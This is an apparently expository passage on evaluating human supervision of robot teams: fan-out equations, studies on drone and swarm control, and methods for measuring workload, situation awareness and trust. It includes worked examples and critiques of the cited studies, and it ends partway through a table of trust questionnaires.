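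Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, or AT, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. The equation became:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If a robot keeps working while the person instructs it, as a car does while someone steers, its activity time is NT + IE and the result matches that of the 2003 formula. If it stands still while being instructed, the result is one lower. Evaluators who compare published fan-outs need to check which version each study used.

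One way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the mission result stops improving, which takes many runs. Olsen and Wood used a quicker method. They gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were active on average.

The players had to search a maze on a screen, most of it hidden until a robot reached it, and touch ten targets as quickly as possible. They controlled each robot by dragging its goal with the mouse. The "simple" robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The "plan" robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and planned a path around them. Some of the first paid volunteers hardly tried, so Olsen and Wood turned the experiment into races with cash prizes. In the first competition, eight players each ran eight races with 18 robots, in mazes with an obstacle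 density of 35 percent.

Players spend most of the interaction time thinking, so Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing activity time by measured fan-out, and called the result interaction effort. Because all three robots had the same controls, Olsen and Wood reasoned that the calculated effort should be the same for each if the equation was right.

| Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Effort | Effort with fewer obstacles | Effort on a smaller screen |
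|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

Fan-out more than tripled from the simple robot to the plan robot, while effort hardly changed. In a second competition, with an obstacle density of 22 percent, the plan robot's fan-out rose to 9.09, and again the efforts did not differ significantly. Olsen and Wood took these results as support for the equation. In a third competition, they cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so players had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by 46 percent for the simple robot and by about 25 percent for the other two, which suggested that the measure could be used to detect a worse interface.

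The fourth competition varied the robots' speed. As the bounce robot's speed rose from 3 to 15 units, its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and its effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to players spending less time monitoring and switching between robots when fewer are running. At the highest speed tested for the simple robot, fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning that players couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

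These results also show that fan-out can be a poor measure of the work robots do. Multiplying the average number of moving robots by their speed gives the total distance they cover per unit of time. For the bounce robot, that distance was about 80 percent greater at the highest speed than at the lowest, although fan-out was almost two-thirds lower. Fan-out was best at the lowest speed, so an evaluator who used it to choose a speed would have chosen the slowest robots.

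### What a constant effort means

The definitions of activity time and measured fan-out lead to a simpler reading of the constant effort. Suppose a race lasts for a time T and the player gives C commands. Each command keeps a robot active for AT on average, so the robots' active times add up to C × AT. Measured fan-out is the average number of robots active at once, which is this total divided by T. Therefore:

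effort = AT / fan-out = AT / (C × AT / T) = T / C

Activity time cancels out, and what remains is mission time per command. For example, if a player gives 200 commands in 600 seconds and each keeps a robot moving for 9 seconds, the active times add up to 1,800 seconds and the fan-out is 3. Effort is 9/3, or 3 seconds, which is also 600/200. (The efforts in the table differ slightly from the ratios of the printed averages, as they would if Olsen and Wood had calculated effort for each race and then averaged.)

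So an effort of about 3 for every robot means that players gave commands at about the same rate whichever robot they had, roughly one every three seconds if the times are in seconds. An evaluator could have learned this by timing the players and counting their commands, without knowing which robots were active.

This considerably weakens the claimed validation. The fan-out equation could not have failed the test, because Olsen and Wood used it to calculate the effort. The test could only have disproved that the effort was constant, which is a finding about the players' pace. One good explanation is that each command took about three seconds of thought and action and the players were always busy, in which case time per command does estimate interaction time. But players who clicked at a habitual pace would have produced the same result. A player who sat idle for half the race would also have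 made the interface look difficult, which is why the unmotivated volunteers were such a problem.

The evidence that effort was constant is not strong either. In the mazes with fewer obstacles, effort was 26 percent higher for the bounce robot than for the plan robot, but Olsen and Wood treated this as no difference because it wasn't statistically significant. It is about as large as the increase for those two robots that they attributed to the smaller screen. The speed test further weakens the evidence, because the interface stayed the same, yet as the robots got faster, players gave the bounce robot commands more often and the simple robot less often. Time per command is still an easy way to compare two interfaces, provided the robots, the task and the players' motivation stay the same and the players have no idle time.

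### Predicting the best number of robots

A developer would like to test an operator with a few robots and predict how many that operator could handle. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked whether this works using the object-collecting experiment whose scoring rule the previous section described. Twelve people worked with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, they also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a sensor picture.

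The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they fetched more of them from deep inside the maze. They also left significantly more robots behind when time ran out than teams of two and four. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

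Crandall and Cummings then used the data from each team size separately to predict this best size, with four methods from earlier research.

| Method | How it estimates fan-out | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Active robots | Average number of robots active at once | Rose with the size of the team tested; about 4 from the eight-robot sessions |
| Neglect and interaction time | NT / IE + 1 | Rose almost in a straight line with team size; between 4 and 6 only from the six- and eight-robot sessions |
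| Waiting time included | NT / (IE + WT) + 1 | Similar from every team size, but too low |
| Performance curves | Estimates the score for each team size from how robots perform with and without attention | 3 from the two-, four- and eight-robot sessions, 5 from the six-robot sessions |

The first method could not work with small teams, because someone who has only two robots can't keep more than two active. It also counts a robot as active when it is driving somewhere useless. Its estimate from the eight-robot sessions was reasonable, but getting that estimate requires the large trial that the prediction was supposed to replace. The second method has the same drawback. The third was the most consistent because waiting grew along with neglect time and offset it. None of the four methods predicted the observed range from every team size.

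Crandall and Cummings had more success with a computer simulation that included how operators chose which robot to help and how long they took to choose. It reproduced the general trend in objects collected and robots lost, though it predicted slightly worse results than the teams achieved. Its predictions were less accurate for team sizes further from the one that supplied the data, particularly when the data came from two-robot teams.

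### Why neglect time is not a property of the robot alone

Neglect time caused most of the trouble. With eight robots instead of two, the average interaction was only 2.34 seconds shorter, but neglect time was drastically longer, even though the robots were the same. Crandall and Cummings give two reasons. People with few robots had time to micromanage and often changed a robot's route before it had finished, while people with many robots left them alone until they arrived. People with many robots also sent them to more distant objects, which took longer to reach.

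Trust has a similar effect. Suppose a robot can safely drive alone for 40 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention. An operator who trusts it leaves it alone for the full 40 seconds and has a fan-out of 5. A nervous operator who checks and redirects it after 15 seconds has a fan-out of 2.5. Olsen and Goodrich found that neglect time fell when users had less trust in the robot's intelligence, and noted that these users also set it more cautious goals. Their caution may be justified, because a robot can look effective while driving quickly towards a dead end, and a person who sees the dead end coming is right to step in.

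Neglect time is worth measuring both ways, first with nobody watching and then with operators who can step in whenever they like. If the robot runs for 40 seconds in the first test and 15 in the second, improving its autonomy may help little until the developer finds out why people step in so early. A trust questionnaire could help explain this, as could a recording of what the robot was about to do when the operator stepped in. Each figure applies only to the terrain, speed, threshold and team size used in the test, so a report should state all of these with it.

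### One person and a fleet of drones in 2026

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, cites the rule that nobody in US civil airspace may fly or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many drones one person could manage if the rules allowed it.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated the fan-out, or number of robots one person can control, for a simulated fleet of drones that inspected city buildings. The pilot wore a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the area. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilot had to relaunch them after charging and take over when one lost its satellite position. The pilot could also redirect drones to buildings that needed more coverage. Xu and colleagues used early trials and the planned rate of events to calculate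 that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.81 seconds on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gave a fan-out of 10.6.

Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Xu and colleagues concluded that pilots could manage 5 to 10 while staying aware of the situation. They call the calculated limit of 10.6 drones an upper bound, because radio delays and faults in real flights would lengthen interactions and shorten the time between them. Keeping operators busy no more than 70 percent of the time would lower the calculated limit to seven.

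The number of drones one pilot can control still depends on what the evaluator wants from the pilot. On average, each drone covered 39.6 inspection points in the fleet of 5, 38.2 in the fleet of 10 and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. Total coverage therefore rose from 198 points to 382 and then to about 480, so 15 drones were best for coverage alone. There were only 532 points, which left the largest fleet few more to cover. But when the experimenters paused the simulation and asked about the state of the drones, the average score dropped from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator might therefore choose 15 drones for mapping buildings but only 5 if the pilot has to be ready for an emergency.

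The pilots also changed how they worked as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, they intervened more by hand, and one described changing routes to finish small buildings first. With 15, most relied on the automation and reacted to alarms. Crandall and Cummings saw the same shift among their participants. A fan-out calculated from one style of supervision may therefore not apply to another. Six pilots in a calm civil simulation can't show what soldiers could manage under fire, and Xu and colleagues say they did not test military use.

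Averages can understate how hard it is for one person to control many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, measured how much help one robot needed in each of four tasks and multiplied the result by ten. In the most demanding task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would take up 31 percent of a person's time. By the same ratio, one person could run 32 robots. But the paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait, and it did not test a group of robots.

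Fleets also change size during a mission as drones fail or return. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how this affects the people monitoring them. They showed 34 participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared, and asked for its colour and a rating of mental workload. Compared with when the number of drones stayed constant, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. These differences faded with larger changes. The effects were modest and concerned ratings more than accuracy, and watching coloured dots is very different from commanding a mission. Still, testing 16 drones straight after 20 may produce a different workload rating from testing them after 12, so the order of fleet sizes should vary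 between participants.

### Commanding groups instead of robots

The DARPA swarm of 100 robots seems to refute the older limits, but it differed from the earlier research partly in the robots used and more in what the commander had to do. IEEE Spectrum reports that some earlier theories, and Adams's own early work, suggested that one person's ability to handle large numbers of robots was limited. According to Adams, experiments had found that workload rose with the number of ground robots, which often reduced overall performance. Adams notes that this research dealt mainly with ground vehicles, which have to cope with curbs and other barriers that drones often avoid.

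In the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the commander usually gave orders to groups of robots. Adams and colleagues report that the commander could tell the swarm to survey a building without naming any vehicles. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, and they planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. The team had prepared mission plans beforehand, so the commander could start a whole phase with a single signal.

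For a swarm like this, the fan-out of individual robots means little. Crandall and colleagues derived their limit for independent robots, where none can do another's job, but robots in a swarm constantly replace one another. Even small departures from independence can make predictions inaccurate. When 24 people managed three simulated robots that could all collect the same goals, teams made up mostly of less capable robots finished faster in complex mazes than Crandall and colleagues had predicted. The participants had stationed the robots in different areas and waited for goals to appear nearby, ignoring any robot that had nothing to do.

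Groups may be a better unit to measure than single robots. If 100 robots work in six groups, the evaluator can measure how long each group can work without the commander and how much effort a new order takes. The formula was made for numbers this small, but it only fits if the groups have separate tasks. If two groups have to enter a building together, a delay to one also delays the other.

Time per command is misleading when one command moves many robots. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator writes a sentence asking for some houses to be checked, and software turns it into a mission for up to five drones. If each command activates five drones, Olsen and Wood's calculation gives one-fifth of the mission time per command, even if the operator thinks just as long about each sentence. Its developers tested the system without human participants, so its effect on operators is unknown.

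Some of the effort also shifts to the time before the mission. Olsen and Goodrich anticipated this when they counted a designer reprogramming a robot as a form of interaction. An evaluator who starts timing at take-off would miss the hours spent planning a swarm's mission and the work of the people who changed its batteries during the exercise.

The two commanders whom Adams and colleagues studied had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so the exercise does not show that any trained soldier could command 100 robots. The overload figure of about 3 percent comes from an algorithm that estimated their workload every five seconds, mainly from body sensors. The 12,181 estimates cover about 17 hours, of which the commanders were overloaded for about half an hour. The harm from that overload depends on when it occurred. It would matter little while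 the drones were flying home, but a commander overloaded as they reach a defended building may miss the moment to call them off.

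## Measuring workload and situation awareness

The claim that the swarm commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time depends on how researchers measured workload. Evaluators can't observe workload directly, so they have to ask operators about it, test operators' spare capacity, or infer it from physiological signs. They can't observe situation awareness directly either, and operators often don't know what they have missed.

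### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed for aviation in the 1980s. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on 16 experiments in which people rated ten workload-related factors. The questionnaire has six factors: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

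According to the manual that NASA distributed with the software, participants mark each factor on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so a low mark on it means that participants think they did well. Participants then compare the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the factor in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A factor's weight is the number of times a participant chooses it, from 0 to 5.

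Suppose an operator has just supervised four supply robots and gives these answers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 990 |

Dividing 990 by 15 gives a workload score of 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, a version called Raw TLX. This version gives the same operator a score of 310/6, or about 52. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which has no weight in the first score but a weight of one sixth in the second.

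A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which version it used. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) examined 75 human-computer interaction papers that used the questionnaire. Only 14 reported using the raw version, and only two reported using the weighted one.

The evidence that the 15 comparisons are worth making is weak. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues favour the raw version. The choice can still matter when a design changes one factor more than the others. If a better map lowered this operator's mental demand from 80 to 60, the weighted score would fall by nearly 7 points and the raw score by about 3.

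The six ratings are often more useful to a designer than the total. High time pressure suggests that the operator has too many robots, while high frustration may point to a fault in the controls. The evaluator should also check the ratings for mistakes, because the reversed performance line confuses some people, according to NASA's instructions. An operator who meant to mark 10 for very good performance but marked 90 would add about 13 points to the raw score.

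### What the score means

A score of 66 does not mean that the operator was using 66 percent of their capacity. Researchers have not agreed on a score above which workload is too high, and Hart thinks they are a long way from finding one that applies to different tasks. Babaei and colleagues cite a survey of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which two groups who only had to wait scored 12 and 15. They also cite evidence that ratings do not rise evenly with workload, so a task that scores 80 is not a third more demanding than one that scores 60.

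Donmez and colleagues point out that some participants report their peak workload and others their average. Suppose one display produces a steady load of 50 for ten minutes, and another produces a load of 30 for eight minutes and 90 for the other two, when a robot gets stuck. The second display has a lower average, 42, but a much higher peak. Operators who report their average will therefore rate its workload as lower than the first display's, while those who report their peak will rate it as higher. An evaluator can reduce this problem by telling participants which period to rate, or by asking for a quick rating every few minutes, though frequent questions interrupt the work.

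Ratings given after a long mission also depend on memory. A partial remedy in NASA's manual is to replay a video of the operator's activities and stop after each segment for a rating. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings from replays agreed closely with those people gave during the task. This is useful for soldiers, who can't fill in a form while steering a robot.

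People's ratings can also depend on what they did just before. A supervisor may rate controlling six robots as easy after struggling with ten, but not after managing only two. Hart recommends giving participants experiences or instructions that fix what the ends of the scale mean. In a robot trial, participants could all practise the easiest and hardest conditions before rating anything.

Researchers disagree about how well the questionnaire measures workload. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), part of a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, notes that the original paper tested validity but did not report reliability (whether the ratings are consistent) or test whether the six ratings reflect a single underlying quality. Hart concludes from the survey that the questionnaire has reliably detected differences that matter. Babaei and colleagues, however,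 ran an online experiment in which 100 people entered text with an unfamiliar technique, in an easy or a hard version. They found little evidence that NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire agreed with each other or detected the differences in difficulty.

Hart, who helped create the questionnaire, acknowledges that when ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or there was none. The text-entry experiment involved much less varied work than supervising robots. In a particular trial, an evaluator can check whether the questionnaire detects differences in workload by including a condition that is obviously harder, such as one with twice as many robots. If the ratings don't rise in that condition, they can't support a claim that two displays impose the same workload.

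### Giving the operator a second task

Secondary tasks, such as the mental arithmetic that Olsen and Goodrich suggested for estimating free time, avoid the problem that people have different ideas of workload. Suppose an operator can answer 20 arithmetic questions a minute with nothing else to do, 14 while supervising two robots and 6 while supervising six. The decline shows that supervising more robots takes up more of the operator's capacity, even if the robots perform equally well in both cases.

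Giving operators a second task measures their spare capacity only if they put the robots first. An operator who concentrates on the second task, such as mental arithmetic, may neglect the robots and appear to have capacity to spare, so the evaluator has to check that the robots did as well with the second task as without it. The second task also adds to the operator's workload and can make the mission harder than normal. One solution is to use work that is already part of the mission, such as answering routine radio calls.

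The second task also has to need the same kind of attention as the main task. Babaei and colleagues describe the theory that people have several limited mental resources instead of one. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and driving both need the eyes. An operator who is fully occupied watching camera pictures might therefore still answer spoken questions quickly. A visual task, such as spotting symbols at the edge of the screen, would be more likely to reveal the overload.

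Ratings and secondary tasks can give different results for the same person. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people who used unmanned vehicles for an inspection task in space station operations. As workload rose, situation awareness fell by about 20 percent overall. But awareness was related to only one of the two workload measures for half of the participants, to neither for 30 percent, and to both for the remaining fifth. An evaluator who used just one measure could easily have concluded that workload didn't affect a particular operator's awareness.

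### Signals from the body

Mental effort tends to make the heart beat faster and more evenly. The pupils widen, the electrical activity of the brain changes and the skin may sweat. Sensors can record these changes continuously, without the operator having to answer questions, so they can show when workload peaked, which a single rating at the end of the task cannot.

The main difficulty is that things other than workload cause the same changes. Stress, for example, also raises skin conductance. To help separate the two, an evaluator can also record each operator in a stressful situation that requires little thought, such as waiting under simulated shelling with no robots to supervise. If conductance is as high there as during the mission, the evaluator can infer little from it about the load that the robots impose. Physical activity also affects heart measures, since a soldier who has just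 run for cover has a fast pulse whatever the robots are doing.

There is little good evidence that these signals can track workload outside the laboratory. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, covers many of the same sensors because researchers also use them to study awareness. It describes a study in which eye-tracking measures became less reliable outside the laboratory because the light varied. Eye-tracking measures also depend on a person's age and eye colour. Heart measures need time to settle, so they are unsuitable for short tasks. None of the 14 reviews gave reliability figures for bodily measures of awareness. The Fort Campbell exercise shows that researchers can collect body data from swarm commanders in the field, but the accuracy of the overload figure depends on the algorithm that estimated workload from those data.

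Brain signals have produced mixed results even indoors. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* compared two kinds of sensor during a standard set of computer tasks. An index based on electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, was related to awareness. A measure of blood oxygen in the brain was not, although its variation predicted how well people did the tasks. The electrical signals were 76 percent accurate at distinguishing people who were doing the tasks from people who were only monitoring automation.

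A model that works for one group of operators may also fail for another. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, based on data from 31 people, shows that it is difficult to predict the awareness of pilots whose data the model was not trained on. A trial that relies on body sensors should therefore allow time to calibrate them for each soldier.

### Freezing the task and asking questions

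Military test programmes often require a new system to maintain or improve situation awareness. Yet they have no standard way of measuring it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023). The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The evaluator stops the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions about the situation. The evaluator then compares the answers with what was really happening. Xu and colleagues used such pauses to test the drone pilots' awareness.

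The questions have to cover what the operator needs to know, so the evaluator analyzes the task before writing them. Steinfeld and colleagues describe researchers who studied when people had to intervene with a self-driving off-road vehicle and based their questions on those interventions. The same approach works for the supervisor of four supply robots. If the supervisor often had to reroute a robot in earlier runs because it was using too much power in mud, the evaluator works out what the supervisor needed to perceive, understand and anticipate to step in on time.

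| Level of awareness | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which robot has the lowest battery charge? | The robots' data at the moment of the freeze |
| Understanding | Why is robot 3 behind schedule: mud, an obstacle, a lost radio link or a fault? | The problem that the evaluator built into the scenario |
| Anticipating | If nobody steps in, which robot will stop first? | A copy of the simulation that runs on without the operator |

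The last question needs the words "if nobody steps in". Without them, a supervisor who already plans to reroute robot 3 might correctly name another robot and lose the point. Each question should also have a definite answer. "Is the mission going well?" is a matter of opinion, and a supervisor could answer it correctly without knowing anything about the robots.

Evaluators need to allow for guessing. A supervisor who guesses among four robots will be right a quarter of the time, so a score of 55 percent on such questions is only 40 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, since (55 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.4. Evaluators should also report the three levels of situation awareness separately. A supervisor may read every robot's battery charge correctly and still not realise that one is about to stop. That problem needs a different remedy than a display that hides the battery charge does.

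*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the current best practice. It cites an analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5 percent of them, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Common departures from the method included asking questions only at the end, stopping only once or twice, and combining all the answers into one score. These figures are encouraging but probably too high. Endsley, who carried out the analysis, also invented SAGAT. The researchers in the studies expected differences but didn't know that they existed, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

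Lau and Boring (2022), in *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, note that researchers tailor many measures, including situation awareness questions, to individual studies. Researchers often don't know whether a method's general reliability and validity carry over to the tailored version. A pilot trial can show whether experienced supervisors answer the tailored questions better than beginners do. If they don't, the questions probably cover details that supervisors don't need.

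### Does the freeze spoil the test?

Donmez and colleagues object that freezing a task creates an artificial situation and may affect performance, workload and any measure that involves time. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that none of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT's effects found that it harmed performance or increased workload. Some of the reviews it covers still warn that freezes can change awareness itself. For example, a supervisor who has just been asked which robot has the lowest battery may well watch the batteries more closely afterwards. To guard against these effects, an evaluator can take mission results from runs without freezes and awareness scores from separate runs with them, and vary the topics of the questions.

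Another objection is that blank screens make SAGAT a memory test, when a supervisor doesn't need to remember a battery level that is always on display. Endsley's analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that the scores don't simply reflect who remembers best. Still, supervisors also need to know where to find information quickly, and a freeze can't measure that.

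The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks operators questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The evaluator records the speed and accuracy of their answers. A colleague can also ask the questions over the radio as part of the scenario, which makes the method more practical for field trials, where evaluators cannot pause events. But operators may put off a question until they are less busy, so the evaluator learns least about the busiest moments, which matter most. Busy operators also answer more slowly, so SPAM scores are related to workload. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 percent of studies, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or increased workload.

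### Asking people how aware they were

The easiest method is to ask operators to rate their own awareness after the mission, using a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Donmez and colleagues object that people can't report what they failed to notice. The ratings therefore reflect how aware operators believe they were. A supervisor who never saw that robot 3 was stuck, for example, may sincerely report excellent awareness.

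People use different standards to rate their own situation awareness. Donmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half of the participants rated their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had overlooked. Two supervisors who noticed the same things could therefore give very different ratings. The result of the mission can also affect the ratings, because people who succeeded tend to assume that they knew what was going on. Explaining the scale more carefully may lead people to use the same standard, but they still won't be aware of what they missed.

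Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant relationship, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. Self-ratings can still be useful as a measure of confidence. In a method called QUASA, people answer factual questions and rate how sure they are of each answer. In one study, SART ratings rose with people's confidence but fell as their accuracy increased. The gap between confidence and accuracy is worth knowing in a military trial, because a supervisor who is right half the time but certain may send a robot into a minefield, while an equally accurate but unsure one will probably check before acting.

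Trained observers can instead rate awareness by watching whether a soldier checks the right displays or passes on warnings. In a small infantry study with 14 participants, their ratings agreed with SAGAT scores. Observers can work in the field without interrupting anyone, but they see only behaviour, so they may give a low rating to a quiet soldier who has understood everything.

All of these methods are harder to apply to a command post. Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement*, an older review prompted partly by friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, concluded that no valid and reliable technique for command and control had yet emerged. At the river crossing, the intelligence officer may know where the enemy is and the engineer how much weight the bridge can bear, while the commander knows neither in detail. Questioning only the commander would miss much of what the staff knows, and adding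 up everyone's answers would not show whether the right person had the information when it was needed.

### When workload and performance part company

Operators with capacity to spare can meet extra demands by working harder. As Donmez and colleagues explain, performance therefore stays flat as workload rises and breaks down only when workload becomes high. Suppose an operator's workload score rises from 30 with two robots to 45 with four and 60 with six, and every delivery arrives on time. With eight robots, the score reaches 75 and a third of the deliveries arrive late. An evaluator who recorded only whether deliveries were on time would see no difference between two robots and six, although the operator with six was much closer to failing.

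High workload with good results is a warning sign. Hart notes that performing well on a difficult task can require more effort from an operator than is acceptable. The evaluator should test how long the operator can sustain that performance by running a longer mission or introducing a fault near the end.

Lower workload is harder to interpret when results don't change. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had five minutes to search a mock disaster site for victims with a real robot, which they could drive or leave to follow a planned route. Meanwhile, they had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images. In one of their two runs, the screen displayed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with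 the robot's laser sensor. The 14 participants in the analysis gave significantly lower NASA-TLX workload ratings with these scores, but they didn't do significantly better on the shapes or at getting the robot to the finish in time.

The display may have left operators with spare capacity that the mission didn't require. They may also have simply liked it, or 14 people may have been too few to reveal an improvement. The workload result is itself uncertain because Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for the chance that one would differ by luck, which they justified by calling the study exploratory. The probability of a workload difference this large arising by chance was 0.007, while a strict correction for 12 comparisons would require less than about 0.004. Participants also reacted faster to changes in the situation, but the system sounded a warning when a score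 rose, so the sound may have helped as much as the scores. A good next step would be to make the mission harder until people using the old display begin to fail, and see whether people using the new one fail only at a higher difficulty.

Workload can also be high when there is almost nothing to do. Hart cites research showing that watching for rare events can be very demanding because it is boring. Giving a robot more autonomy may therefore replace the effort of steering with the effort of staying alert. More autonomy may also reduce awareness. In the study of brain signals, people who only monitored automation scored about half as high on awareness as people who did the tasks themselves, so an operator with a low workload score may not be ready to take over.

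An operator who performs poorly despite a low workload may have missed the problem, which awareness questions can reveal, or may have given up on part of the task. Babaei and colleagues point out that people sometimes cope with overload by lowering their goals. A supervisor who stops trying to save a stuck robot may report less workload than one who keeps trying. An evaluator who ranked two displays by workload alone would then favour the one that led the supervisor to give up.

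When high workload and poor performance occur together, the workload may not have caused the poor performance, because failing can also make a task feel harder. Part of the correlation also comes from how NASA-TLX is scored, since it counts participants' poor ratings of their own performance as higher workload. Evaluators testing whether workload predicts mission results should therefore also run the analysis without the performance rating, and collect all ratings before telling participants how they did.

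*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate relationship between situation awareness and task performance. A supervisor may know that a robot is about to stop but have no way to prevent it. Better information won't help in that case, so the designer should improve the controls or the robot.

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on what the trial is for. Lau and Boring argue that evaluators must specify the decision a test will inform before they can establish whether the test is valid in practice. If a crew performs equally well with two displays but consistently reports less workload with one, that may be reason enough to choose that display. To decide that one soldier can safely supervise six robots in combat, the evaluator would also have to know whether the soldier notices when a robot fails and how much capacity the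 soldier has left to deal with it.

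## Measuring trust

Evaluators want to know how much people trust a machine because both too little and too much trust can cause problems. A soldier who notices everything and has time to spare may still steer an autonomous robot by hand all day out of distrust, while another may trust the same robot so much that he lets it drive into a ditch. Trust is an attitude, so evaluators can't observe it directly. Most use questionnaires, and some try to infer trust from what people do or where they look.

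### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and liking

An operator can rely completely on a robot they hardly trust. Suppose a wounded soldier is lying in the open under fire, and the only way to fetch them without risking more lives is to send a robot that tipped over in training last week. The operator expects it to tip over again but sends it anyway. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) gives two everyday reasons why people use machines they don't trust: they are bored, or the task is too strenuous to do alone.

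A robot that has completed 95 of its last 100 runs over similar ground is fairly trustworthy, and an operator who distrusts it is probably mistaken. Trustworthiness is a quality of the machine, so evaluators establish it by testing the machine, not by asking the operator. Pomales (2025), in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, warns that people often confuse trust with trustworthiness and reports that the US Department of Defense now follows NIST's definitions. However, the definition of trustworthiness that Pomales quotes covers whether a system keeps information confidential, intact and available. A robot could meet that standard and still tip over with a casualty on board, so evaluators should define the word in their test reports.

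Liking a robot is also different from trusting it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the medal for wounded American soldiers. The paper uses this example to show how easily trust can develop. But the medals may equally have expressed fondness or a sense of humour, and they suggest that the robot was damaged repeatedly. The paper also describes an armed robot that US forces sent to Iraq in 2007. It worked, but soldiers never used it in the field because they didn't trust it to function properly in dangerous situations.

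### Four questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 questionnaires on trust in technology, along with many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. Yagoda's thesis *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?* (2011), supervised by Gillan, produced a scale specifically for robots. Schaefer's *Measuring Trust in Human Robot Interactions* (2016) describes another, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. Wojton, Porter and colleagues created the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for military testing.

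| Questionnaire | Length | Sample content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 statements | "The system is deceptive"; "I am confident in the system" | Ratings of words related to trust |
| Yagoda's scale | One statement for each of some three dozen topics | "The sensor data is dependable"; "Team coordination is dependable" | Expert ratings, then an online survey about a military video |
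| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 items, or 14 in the short form | The percentage of the time that a robot will act consistently, or malfunction | A review of over 700 articles, then expert checks and tests with tasks |
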